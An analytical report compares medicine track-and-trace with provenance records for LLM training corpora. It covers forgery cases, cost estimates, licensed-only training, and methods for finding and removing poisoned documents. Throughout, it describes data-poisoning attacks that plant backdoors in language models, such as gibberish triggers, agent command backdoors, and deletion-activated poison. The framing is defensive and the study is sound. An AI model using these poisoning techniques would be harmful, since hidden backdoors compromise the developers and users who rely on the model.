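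The forgers would have needed a real company to sign for them, and a licensed Texas wholesaler might have done so. Gilead's complaint alleges that the wholesaler let an unlicensed supplier's bottles pass through its books for up to $1,500 an order. Safe Chain's purchase orders listed the payment as a "PASS THROUGH FEE". Because the wholesaler's signature would have been genuine, cryptography would have made the fraud more expensive and left better evidence, but it could not have shown that the wholesaler handled the bottles in good faith.

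For training data, the results depend on where the deception takes place:

| Method in medicine | Counterpart in data | Known cases in data | Would hashes, signatures and logs stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sales history | Invented source of a document | Copies of newspaper sites, but no known case in a pretraining corpus | Yes, if the named source signs its pages or a public archive holds them |
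| Refilled bottle | Hostile text on a reputable page | Break-ins at news sites, comments in simulation | Only if the text changed after collection |
| Copied serial number | Copied signature or stolen key | Stolen keys used for malware and email, none known for datasets | A copied signature, yes. A stolen key, only after its owner notices |
| Stolen stock with new invoices | Old domain with a new owner, or bad dataset on a trusted host | A revived technology site, an altered model in a demonstration | No for the domain. For the dataset, only if someone altered a signed original |

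Cryptography also stops split-view poisoning. Stronger signatures would not help against the Pravda network, because its sites could truthfully sign every article. Nor would they help when a newspaper signs a page before discovering that someone has broken into its website, or when an old domain has a new owner.

People discovered most of the medicine frauds by comparing the records with something else. The Texas pharmacist compared a sales history with a price, Gilead's laboratory compared one adhesive with another, and the German distributor compared the numbers on vials with the numbers on boxes. Only the fake Ozempic and the fake Avastin were discovered through an automatic scan. Developers can similarly check a document's source by looking the document up in an archive or finding out when a domain changed hands, but they have much less to compare when the source is genuine and the problem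 is in the text.

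## What tracing costs

Estimates of what tracing costs a single pharmacy range from €530 a year to $110,000 in the first year. Differences between the EU and US systems explain part of the gap, but the source of each estimate also matters. Nearly all the published figures are forecasts rather than records of spending, and most come from organisations that stood to gain from a low or a high figure.

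### Three cents a pack in the European Union

Rotaru, in *European Medicines Verification System*, put the cost at about 3 euro cents a pack around the time EU scanning began in 2019. Rotaru worked for EFPIA, the European drugmakers' association, and had a reason to prefer a low figure when answering people who asked whether the system was worth the money. But EFPIA's members pay much of the cost and should know roughly what it is.

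Rotaru doesn't break the figure down, but it is close to the sum of two estimates in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2015): 1.6 cents for putting a code on each pack and 1.3 to 2.2 cents for the databases. This only weakly supports the figure, because both estimates came from industry. EFPIA supplied the estimate for the codes, and a European medicines-quality body confirmed it. The database estimate came from a pilot project by trade associations that wanted industry to run the permanent system.

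The Commission also had consultants compare estimates from across the trade, which gave a much wider range:

| Who pays | For what | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | Codes on packs | €51–325 million |
| Manufacturers | Databases | €100–400 million |
| Wholesalers | Scanning, software and warehouse space | €33 million |
| Pharmacies, hospitals and dispensing doctors | Scanners, software and training | €21–75 million |
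| Total | | €205–833 million |

Manufacturers pay at least 74% of the total, because the directive makes them pay for the databases as well as the codes. Makers of generic medicines run two-thirds of the packaging lines, so they pay most of the cost of the codes even though they tend to be smaller companies. The Commission expected the whole system to cost less than 1% of the value of the medicines produced.

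The top of the Commission's range for a pharmacy, €530 a year, is probably too low. The Commission assumed that running costs would stay the same once a pharmacy had bought its equipment, but staff have since had to deal with millions of false alerts. The total also leaves out the tamper seal, which the Commission did not have to assess.

Wholesalers expected to scan about 376 million packs a year, only 3% of those they handle. At €33 million, that is almost 9 cents per pack scanned, three times Rotaru's figure for the entire system. Much of the money goes on staff to unpack pallets and the space they need. Wholesalers objected to scanning every pack, and the Commission dropped the idea. Checking every document in a dataset at every hand-over costs far less because there is nothing to unpack.

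### The price of stopping one falsified pack

Rotaru counts 15 billion prescription packs a year and takes from the Commission an estimate that 0.005% of packs in the legal supply chain are falsified. That gives a cost for each falsified pack:

€0.03 × 15 billion = €450 million a year

0.00005 × 15 billion = 750,000 falsified packs

€450 million ÷ 750,000 = €600

The Commission's document gives 1.5 million falsified packs for the same percentage, apparently because it counted all medicines and not only prescription ones. The €600 does not change, even if the system handles 10 billion packs, as Mjaanes reports, because the number of packs cancels out. The result depends on the cost per pack and the share that is falsified, and that share is very uncertain.

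| Share falsified | Falsified packs | Cost of each at €450 million | Cost of each at €205–833 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 750,000 | €600 | about €270–1,110 |
| 0.0005% | 75,000 | €6,000 | about €2,730–11,110 |

The true share may well have been lower. The 0.005% figure dates from 2008, and Rotaru describes it as a rough estimate from past seizures. The Commission knew of only 15 cases in the legal supply chain in 2014. If those cases had accounted for all 750,000 packs, the average case would have involved 50,000. Either most falsified packs went unnoticed or there were far fewer than 750,000.

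Even €6,000 might be a fair price for keeping a fake cancer medicine from a patient. But the real cost per pack stopped must be higher, because the calculation assumes that scanning stops every falsified pack and that nothing else would have stopped any of them.

### Seventeen cents a prescription in the United States

The best-known US figure comes from a 2020 paper by Chien, de Jesus and colleagues, who projected that the DSCSA would cost 17 cents a unit. The team, from UCLA Health and the blockchain software vendor LedgerDomain, had built a tracing system for an FDA pilot program and tested it live on eight packages of one medicine.

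The 17 cents is the sum of two costs, divided by 4.2 billion prescriptions a year. Labor comes to $365 million, based on two scans per prescription at 3.16 seconds each and the average wage of pharmacists and technicians plus benefits. Equipment and training come to $364 million, or $1,000 every two years for every pharmacist and pharmacy technician in the country.

The scanning time used here is the fastest the team measured. In an earlier trial of 33 packages, scanning took nine seconds per package, which would put the cost at about 33 cents. On the other hand, the DSCSA doesn't require pharmacies to scan each package when they dispense it, so many of these scans might never happen. The estimate also leaves out manufacturers and wholesalers. Chien and colleagues calculated that a faster, blockchain-based network would need only one scan and cut the cost to 13 cents. That conclusion favored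 the interests of one of the two employers.

Pharmacies had estimated a much higher cost before Congress passed the law. Healthcare Packaging's *Track-and-trace mandate could be costly* reports a study by a coalition of two pharmacy associations, which put the cost at $84,000 to $110,000 per store in the first year. This covered equipment, software and extra labor, but not data centers. The coalition said the cost could reach 2% of a pharmacy's annual sales, in an industry with a 3% profit margin. It was urging Congress to reject an earlier tracing bill, so it had a strong incentive to choose pessimistic assumptions.

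Cost also depends on where the records are kept. Nabiyeva and Wu's MIT thesis, *Serialization of Prescription Drugs in the US*, modelled ten years of costs under eight designs. In the model, central databases cost 67 to 96% more than letting each company keep its own records, but Nabiyeva and Wu still recommended a central database run by manufacturers because they thought it would be more reliable. The choice should matter much less for text, because a central log needs only one short root for each dataset, whereas a central medicine database needs an entry for every pack.

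### An estimate for a web corpus

A similar calculation for text can use DCLM-Pool, which contains the extracted text of all Common Crawl releases before 2023. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives its size as 240 trillion tokens. Assuming 1,200 tokens per document, that is 200 billion documents, somewhat fewer than the Olmo 3 team started with. Publishers cannot sign what a crawler saved years ago, so the estimate is for collecting a new corpus of this size.

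It also assumes that an archived page takes up 40 kilobytes after compression and a token of extracted text four bytes. The archived copies then fill 8 petabytes (8,000 terabytes), and the text fills about 1 petabyte more. All labor costs an assumed $50 an hour, except for signing, where the figure is a lump sum.

| Cost | Measured | Assumed | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing pages and text | A third of a gigabyte per second, from Gan and Ghodsi's tests of a conventional processor | 9 petabytes, $1 per processor-hour | $7,500 |
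| Storing archived copies | – | 8 petabytes, $20 per terabyte per month | $1.9 million |
| Signing the dataset | – | $100,000 for staff to guard the key and run a log | $100,000 |
| Changing publishers' systems | 40.2 million hosts in one monthly crawl | One hour of work per host | $2.0 billion |
| Investigating alerts | – | 0.05% of documents fail, for 10,000 separate reasons that take an hour each | $500,000 |

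Publishers' systems account for 99.9% of the total cost. Everything else comes to about $2.5 million, three-quarters of it for storage, and Common Crawl already stores its archive. Publishers' systems would still make up nearly all of the cost even if the assumptions were badly wrong. For example, if storage cost ten times as much, it would still be less than 1% of the cost of publishers' systems.

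The hour per host is the most important assumption, and a site owner who had to learn what a signing key is would probably need longer. But many owners would not have to do anything if their website platform turned signing on for everyone. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of the notices that tell AI crawlers what they may take, found that these often come from a platform's default settings. It also cites research showing that few owners act without such defaults: TDMRep, an optional file in which owners can reserve their rights, appeared on only 45 hosts in Common Crawl's data.

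If platforms handled 99% of hosts at negligible cost, the remaining owners' work would cost about $20 million, which is still the largest item. The platforms would also automatically sign planted comments and spam sites.

Alerts could become the largest cost if a developer treated them as medicine regulators do. At the EU's target alert rate, 100 million of the 200 billion documents would fail. The FDA estimates that a report on a suspect medicine takes an hour, according to Chien and colleagues. Spending an hour on each failed document would cost $5 billion. In the table, the developer instead deletes the failures and investigates only their causes. A developer who wanted to examine every failure could filter the corpus first. If filtering kept one document in eighty, as in Olmo 3, 1.25 million alerts would remain, and examining them would cost about $63 million.

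The first year would cost about one US cent per document with the publishers' work included, which is not far from the medicine figures. Without that work, it would cost about a thousandth of a cent. The cheaper version would protect the corpus from changes after collection. The extra $2 billion for the publishers' work would pay for evidence of which sites the pages came from.

Nobody has measured what share of web pages is poisoned, so the estimate can't be converted into a cost per poisoned document the way the EU figures can be converted into a cost per falsified pack. A developer would do better to compare the estimate with the cost of retraining a poisoned model.

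### Models trained without the ordinary web

A developer could avoid the publishers' bill by training only on sources that already have good records, but the model would be weaker if the missing text mattered. No one appears to have trained a large model only on text with a full chain of custody. Several teams have excluded text without a clear license, though a license doesn't show whether text has been tampered with. These teams still had to find out who had published each text and give up most of the web, so their results give a fair idea of how much weaker the model would be.

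Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, drawing on 30 sources that included research papers, government documents, old books and program code. They rejected some sources because people often repost copyrighted work under a false license. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl releases for open-license notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the license covered everything, which in effect produced a small list of approved publishers.

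They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, changing only the data. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web dataset, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on two tests of academic knowledge and school science, but significantly worse than the web-trained models on three tests of everyday common sense.

Kandpal and colleagues suggest one reason is that the Common Pile has little text about subjects such as hobbies and sports, and few personal blogs or tutorials. Earlier research had found that scores on one of those tests depend heavily on such text. The gardener's advice on apple trees is an example, and the owners of pages like it are also among the least likely to sign anything.

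The team's larger models, called Comma, have 7 billion parameters. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at programming. The one trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2. But the competing models dated from 2023 and 2024, and web datasets had improved since then, so the FineWeb comparison better measures what a developer would give up.

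The Comma team also ran short of text and repeated some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. That comparison is not a fair test of data quality, but a developer who wants to train on that many tokens cannot get nearly enough openly licensed text.

### Filling the gap with machine-written text

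In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) came closer to the best web datasets but did not match them. Their corpus of 211 billion tokens combines openly licensed text, government documents and a large amount of text written by language models. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each dataset they compared. On the average of ten tests, their model beat the one trained on the Common Pile's data and came close to the one trained on DCLM.

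The model trained on the new dataset solved 53% of a set of school math problems, compared with 6% for the Common Pile's model and 2% for DCLM's. The lead came mostly from worked problems and instructions, and had little to do with licenses, since a developer could add the same exercises to an ordinary web corpus. In a smaller experiment, removing the worked problems and instructions cut the score from 47% to 3%, while removing the web text cut it only to 41%.

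The recipe has drawbacks for custody. Nguyen and colleagues took much of their web text from existing datasets built on web crawls, and a model had already rephrased some of it. They checked that the models that wrote the exercises had permissive licenses, but such a license doesn't rule out a backdoor. A developer who replaces undocumented web pages with model-written text exchanges many unknown authors for a few known models, each of which contributes far more text.

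### The Dutch and Swiss experiments

The research institute TNO and its partners built the Dutch language model GPT-NL with €13.5 million of public money, according to CIO Platform Nederland's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). IO+ reports that the team trained it from scratch on nearly two trillion tokens so that they could trace every piece of data. They aimed only to match earlier models.

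Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) compares GPT-NL with Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers also took copyright seriously but kept most of the web. GPT-NL's makers used only text they had positive permission to use, and in principle left out the open web and even Wikipedia. Apertus's makers kept web text by default. According to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), they checked sites' robots.txt files in January 2025 and, for sites that blocked AI crawlers by then, removed all text going back to 2013. If they could not find a file, they kept the text.

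The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus beat GPT-NL on all four Dutch tests, although GPT-NL is larger and was built for Dutch. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely better than guessing. Open Future acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment, Apertus had more training data, and GPT-NL's scores were provisional. But a shortage of Dutch text is a plausible cause of GPT-NL's low scores. It had under 55 billion Dutch tokens, while a single public web dataset contains more than 150 billion.

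The shortage is worse for smaller languages because they have fewer alternative sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the openly licensed part of GPT-NL's training data, which includes 36 billion Dutch tokens that no other pretraining corpus contains. The corpus's makers could take another 207 billion English tokens from existing collections. A rule that excluded undocumented pages would therefore leave a Dutch model much shorter of data than an English one.

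Apertus also shows that developers can apply a rule about sources without giving up web data. But a robots.txt file shows what a site owner permits, not whether the text is safe, and the sites that permit crawling can be the less trustworthy ones. Research cited in *Who sets the consent signal?* found that 60% of reputable news sites with such a file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys these files will lose a much larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

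### Who pays and who benefits

Medicine manufacturers benefit financially from tracing their products. The Commission's consultants expected them to gain only about €3 million a year from a drop in counterfeits, far less than the system costs. But industry estimated that replacing different national codes with a single European one could save up to €1 billion a year. Even so, it took a law to make every company join.

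Publishers have no comparable saving. A signature might help a newspaper prove that a copy of its site is fake, but most of the benefit goes to AI developers and their users. Individual developers also have little reason to pay for signing, because any rival can check a public signature without contributing. Many of the publishers whose signatures would be most useful have already opted out of AI crawling.

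Chien and colleagues suggest a way to share costs in medicine, modelled on bottle deposits. Whoever puts a package into the system pays 10 cents, and whoever scans it out at the end receives 10 cents. For text, the developers at the end of the chain would instead have to pay the publishers at the start.

GPT-NL's deal with Dutch news publishers pays them nothing in advance but gives contributors, collectively, half of the model's net license revenue. That share may be almost nothing if the model sells badly. Open Future, which has long argued for a levy on the revenue of all commercial models, points out that only large, organised publishers can negotiate such deals.

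Any payment scheme would also need a unit of payment, such as the document or the site. If developers covered the estimated $2 billion at one cent per document, a newspaper with a million documents in the corpus would receive $10,000, while a gardener with forty would receive 40 cents for an hour's work. A flat $50 per site would be fairer to the gardener, but it would also pay an attacker to register thousands of sites.

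## Using the records to find and remove poison

Some poison will get past any check. When it is found later, good records can save the developer a lot of work, though how much depends on how the attack was discovered. If someone reports a hostile website, the developer knows where to start looking, but if the only sign is that a model starts behaving strangely, the developer has to work back from the behavior to the documents that caused it.

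### Starting from a hostile source

Suppose a security company reports that one person runs 60 small websites and has been planting text on them for a year. A developer has trained two models on web data and wants to know whether either model's training data included text from these sites.

With complete records, the inquiry takes a few database queries. The developer searches the manifest for the 60 addresses and finds that the crawler saved 24,000 of their pages, of which 300 documents survived filtering and deduplication. A language model rewrote 20 of these, but the records link each rewritten text to the hash of the original page. The developer then looks up the 300 documents in the training logs and finds that the older model was never trained on them, but the newer one was, starting at update 1,700 of 500,000.

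Without records, the developer doesn't know which URLs its trillions of tokens of text came from. It can still look up what the 60 sites published in Common Crawl's archive and search the corpus for the same sentences. This should find most of the 280 documents that kept their original wording, but few of the other 20. If the developer did not save the exact corpus behind each model, both models remain suspect, and nobody can tell how early in training the poison appeared.

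### Starting from the model's words

If the only evidence is a bad answer, the simplest approach is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can find a phrase without reading the whole corpus. It picks out long, unusual phrases that appear word for word in both the answer and the training data, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Searching 3.2 billion documents took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

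For most web documents, the tool also shows the original address. If ten matching documents came from three websites, the developer could retrieve everything else from those sites, including any poisoned documents with different wording.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. The method also requires the answer and the document to share the same wording. It should work well against the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, because their documents spelled out the attacker's command. It would probably find nothing for the gibberish backdoor, whose output is random, or for the hidden associations in *Winter Soldier*, where the secret response never appears in the corpus. Small edits can also defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. For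 passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked.

### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions do not depend on matching words. They estimate how a model's output would change if the developer removed one training document and trained again. For a training document *z* and an output *q*, the usual formula is

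influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how training on the document pushes the model's parameters, and ∇L(q) describes the same for the bad output. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the overall error changes as the parameters move. A document scores high if training on it pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the bad output would.

Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scored all 365 million passages in a 160-billion-token corpus for a model with 8 billion parameters. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a newer method has scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters.

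Accuracy is a bigger problem. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For facts that only the model with those sentences had learned, they checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly. At best, 35% of the top ten results mentioned both halves, though the figure reached 86% for one grammatical pattern. Many of the other results were related to the fact, often because they mentioned Paris or France alone, but that is not enough for a developer looking for the source of an attack. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

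Backdoors may be even harder to trace. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed poisoned examples into a fine-tuning set of 5,000 and tried to find them from the model's bad answers. Most existing influence methods did about as well as random guessing. The team's method compares a bad answer with each training example, using the model's internal state just before it answers and the change in that state that would make the answer more likely. At least 99.7% of its top 250 results were poisoned. But the method needs each example to have a prompt and a response, which web pages lack, and the team did not test it on pretraining data.

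Source labels can reduce the work of searching for poison, which, as *Influcoder* (2026) explains, grows with the number of documents searched. If the developer suspects sites that first appeared in the past year, and those sites supplied a million of Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents, scoring only that million would cut the work by a factor of about 3,000. Labels also make low accuracy less of a problem when one correct result leads to a website with hundreds of other poisoned documents. But if the attacker scattered comments over hundreds of unrelated sites, each correct result leads to just one comment.

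Scoring whole sources is less promising. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averaged the influence of up to five documents from each source, and in several subject areas the sources with higher scores tended to be less useful in a direct test. A sample of five documents would also probably miss a single poisoned comment among a newspaper's 10,000 pages.

### Finding the poison as a group

One poisoned document usually has little effect, which is partly why scoring documents one by one works badly. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) searches for groups instead. Its program starts with one input that the model got wrong because of the attack. It splits the training data into two clusters according to how each example affects the model, then makes the model approximately forget one cluster. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the program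 treats that cluster as clean and discards it. It repeats this with the remaining data until it can discard nothing more.

Across attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the program identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. The largest test covered 2.6 million images and took about three and a half hours. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures in a much smaller test, and did not finish a larger one in 15 days.

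These results may not carry over to pretraining. Poison made up 10% of the data in the backdoor tests, whereas 300 poisoned documents would be about one in ten million of Olmo 3's web documents. Forgetting half a web corpus, even approximately, would also be a large training job. But Shan and colleagues expected developers to combine the method with provenance logs, which would show whether the poison came from a bad supplier or a break-in. An investigation also produces examples of clean data, and *SAGE* (2026) proposes using verified examples of both poison and clean data to find the remaining poison.

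### Testing the model without each source

A developer could also use source labels during training, before anyone suspects an attack. Baracaldo and colleagues, who proposed provenance as a defense in 2017, grouped data by source and trained a model with and without each group. They dropped a group if the model did better on a trusted test when trained without it.

This makes sense when bad data damages the model's general performance, as with a faulty or hostile sensor among twenty in a factory. It is a poor way to find a backdoor, which does nothing until the trigger appears. In the agent experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining and the clean one scored 58.3%, so a developer who followed the rule would have kept the poison.

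The method also requires a separate training run for each group, which is practical for twenty sensors and a small classifier but not for millions of websites and a large language model.

### Training many models and letting them vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to limit the harm from poison without detecting it. The developer divides the training data into *k* groups by hashing each example, then trains a separate model on each group. The models vote on every answer. Each poisoned example is in only one model's training data, so it can change at most one vote.

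Suppose nine models classify a file, and seven vote "safe" while two vote "unsafe". In the worst case, each poisoned document switches one vote from the winner to the runner-up:

| Poisoned documents added | Votes for "safe" | Votes for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

The answer is therefore certain to survive any two added documents. In general,

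documents tolerated = ⌊(votes for winner − votes for runner-up) ÷ 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller.

With source records, the developer could put all the documents from a website in the same group instead of assigning each document separately. The formula would then give the number of hostile websites the vote can tolerate, however many documents each one supplies. To withstand the 60 sites in the earlier example, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 120 votes. An attacker could respond by registering more sites.

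Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each group to choose a software tool for each request. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the vote produce a different valid tool call. But running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

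Guarantees for ordinary text are much weaker, because each word depends on the ones before it. With 20 models and the best voting method, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that about the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same if an attacker changed one example, but only about one token if the attacker changed nine examples. Voting did better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest, cutting the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the worst case for a single model.

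None of these guarantees covers pretraining. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once. To avoid this, the developer would have to pretrain each model separately on its own share of the data. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models. Dividing the 4.6 trillion tokens in the corpus behind OLMoTrace among 500 models would leave each with about 9 billion. That is slightly less than the roughly 10 billion that Sindlinger and colleagues give for GPT-2, a model from 2019, so each of the 500 models would be very weak.

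### Making a trained model forget

If the developer has one large model and a list of poisoned documents, the remedy requiring the least computing would be unlearning, which means adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on them. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favorable conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None worked against every attack. Reversing the training steps for the poisoned examples, for instance, helped with an image classifier but not with GPT-2.

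Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect of poison is hard to remove. Poisoned examples move the model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also move it in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the shift. Experiments with simple models supported both explanations. The researchers' language model had only 355 million parameters, and the poison was in its fine-tuning data, so the results are indirect evidence about a large pretrained model. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that success varied widely with the type of attack and the setting.

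Poison is harder to remove when the list of poisoned examples is incomplete. In the image experiments of *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data. Even retraining from scratch without 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough, because the rest recreated the problem. One unlearning method did remove a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

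For a language model, the number of poisoned documents left may matter more than the percentage removed. In tests of a gibberish backdoor, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create it reliably, but 100 were not. A developer who removes 80% of the poisoned documents would leave 50 if the attacker planted 250, but 400 if the attacker planted 2,000.

Developers should also be careful about removing only the data somebody asks them to remove. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who plants poison together with other examples that cancel its effect, then asks for those other examples to be deleted, which activates the attack. If all the examples came from one source, a developer with records could remove them together.

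### Going back or starting again

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Returning to one from before the poison usually saves little work, because developers shuffle their data, which spreads poisoned documents throughout the run. If 300 poisoned documents are in random positions, the first appears on average after 1/301 of the training. In the earlier example, the developer would have to go back to update 1,700 and repeat 99.7% of the work.

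The developer could risk going back only to the point where the model had seen about 100 poisoned documents, a third of the way through. That would save a third of the computing, but a more harmful backdoor might need fewer documents than the gibberish one. The checkpoint would also be hard to test. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure whether a harmful backdoor works until after post-training. In the agent experiment, the backdoor barely showed after pretraining and emerged only once the model had learned the format of a conversation. A checkpoint is much more useful if the training log shows that all the poison came late, for example because an insider added it near the end.

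Otherwise the developer may have to retrain from scratch, as Graf and colleagues warn. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for pretraining at six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 4.6 trillion ≈ 8.8 × 10²³ operations

If a GPU manages 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, this takes about 610,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.2 million. A model that needed a hundred times as much computing would cost about $120 million. Post-training, testing and the delay would add to both figures.

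Keeping records for a large web corpus, without publishers' signatures, would cost an estimated $2.5 million in the first year. That is about twice the cost of retraining the smaller model but only 2% of the cost of retraining the larger one, and it can be spread over several models trained on the same corpus. A developer with records would still have to retrain a poisoned model, but would be less likely to spend $120 million on a second model with the same backdoor. The $2 billion for publishers' signatures is much harder to justify, since it would pay for retraining the larger model about 16 times.

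### Why a model is harder to recall than a medicine

Before any model has trained on a poisoned document, a developer can remove it and keep the rest of the data. Pharmacies can do the same with bad packs when regulators recall a medicine, as they did after the Italian hospital thefts. After training, nobody can remove the document's contribution, because it has affected parameters that millions of other documents also shaped.

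The developer can recall the whole model instead. If people use it through the developer's own service, the developer can switch them all to an older model within minutes, which can be faster than a medicine recall. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can only ask them to stop using it. Some may have fine-tuned it or used its output to train other models. The linked manifests in the 2021 Microsoft design would show which later models came from the bad one, if the makers of those models had published manifests too.

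### Finding the attacker

Shan and colleagues argue that tracing could also deter attackers, since even one who succeeds many times needs to be caught only once. Deterrence works best when the data suppliers are known. In federated learning, for example, many parties train a model together without pooling their data, and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces poison to individual participants. If the participants are hospitals with signed contracts, the others can expel or sue the one responsible.

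Web records usually lead only to a domain, an account or a signing key, any of which an attacker can set up under a false name. The attacker may also have broken into someone else's site. The owners of Safe Chain went to prison partly because they ran a licensed company that investigators could find and a court could punish. A stranger who posts 6,500 comments from another country is much less likely to be found and punished.

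Records can still make repeated attacks harder. Once a developer blocks the 60 websites, their owner has to build new ones and wait for a crawler to collect them. But blocking can also punish innocent site owners. An attacker could plant obvious poison on a rival's site to get it blocked, and the records would correctly list the rival's domain as the source. A developer should therefore find out how the text got onto a site before blocking the site or accusing its owner.
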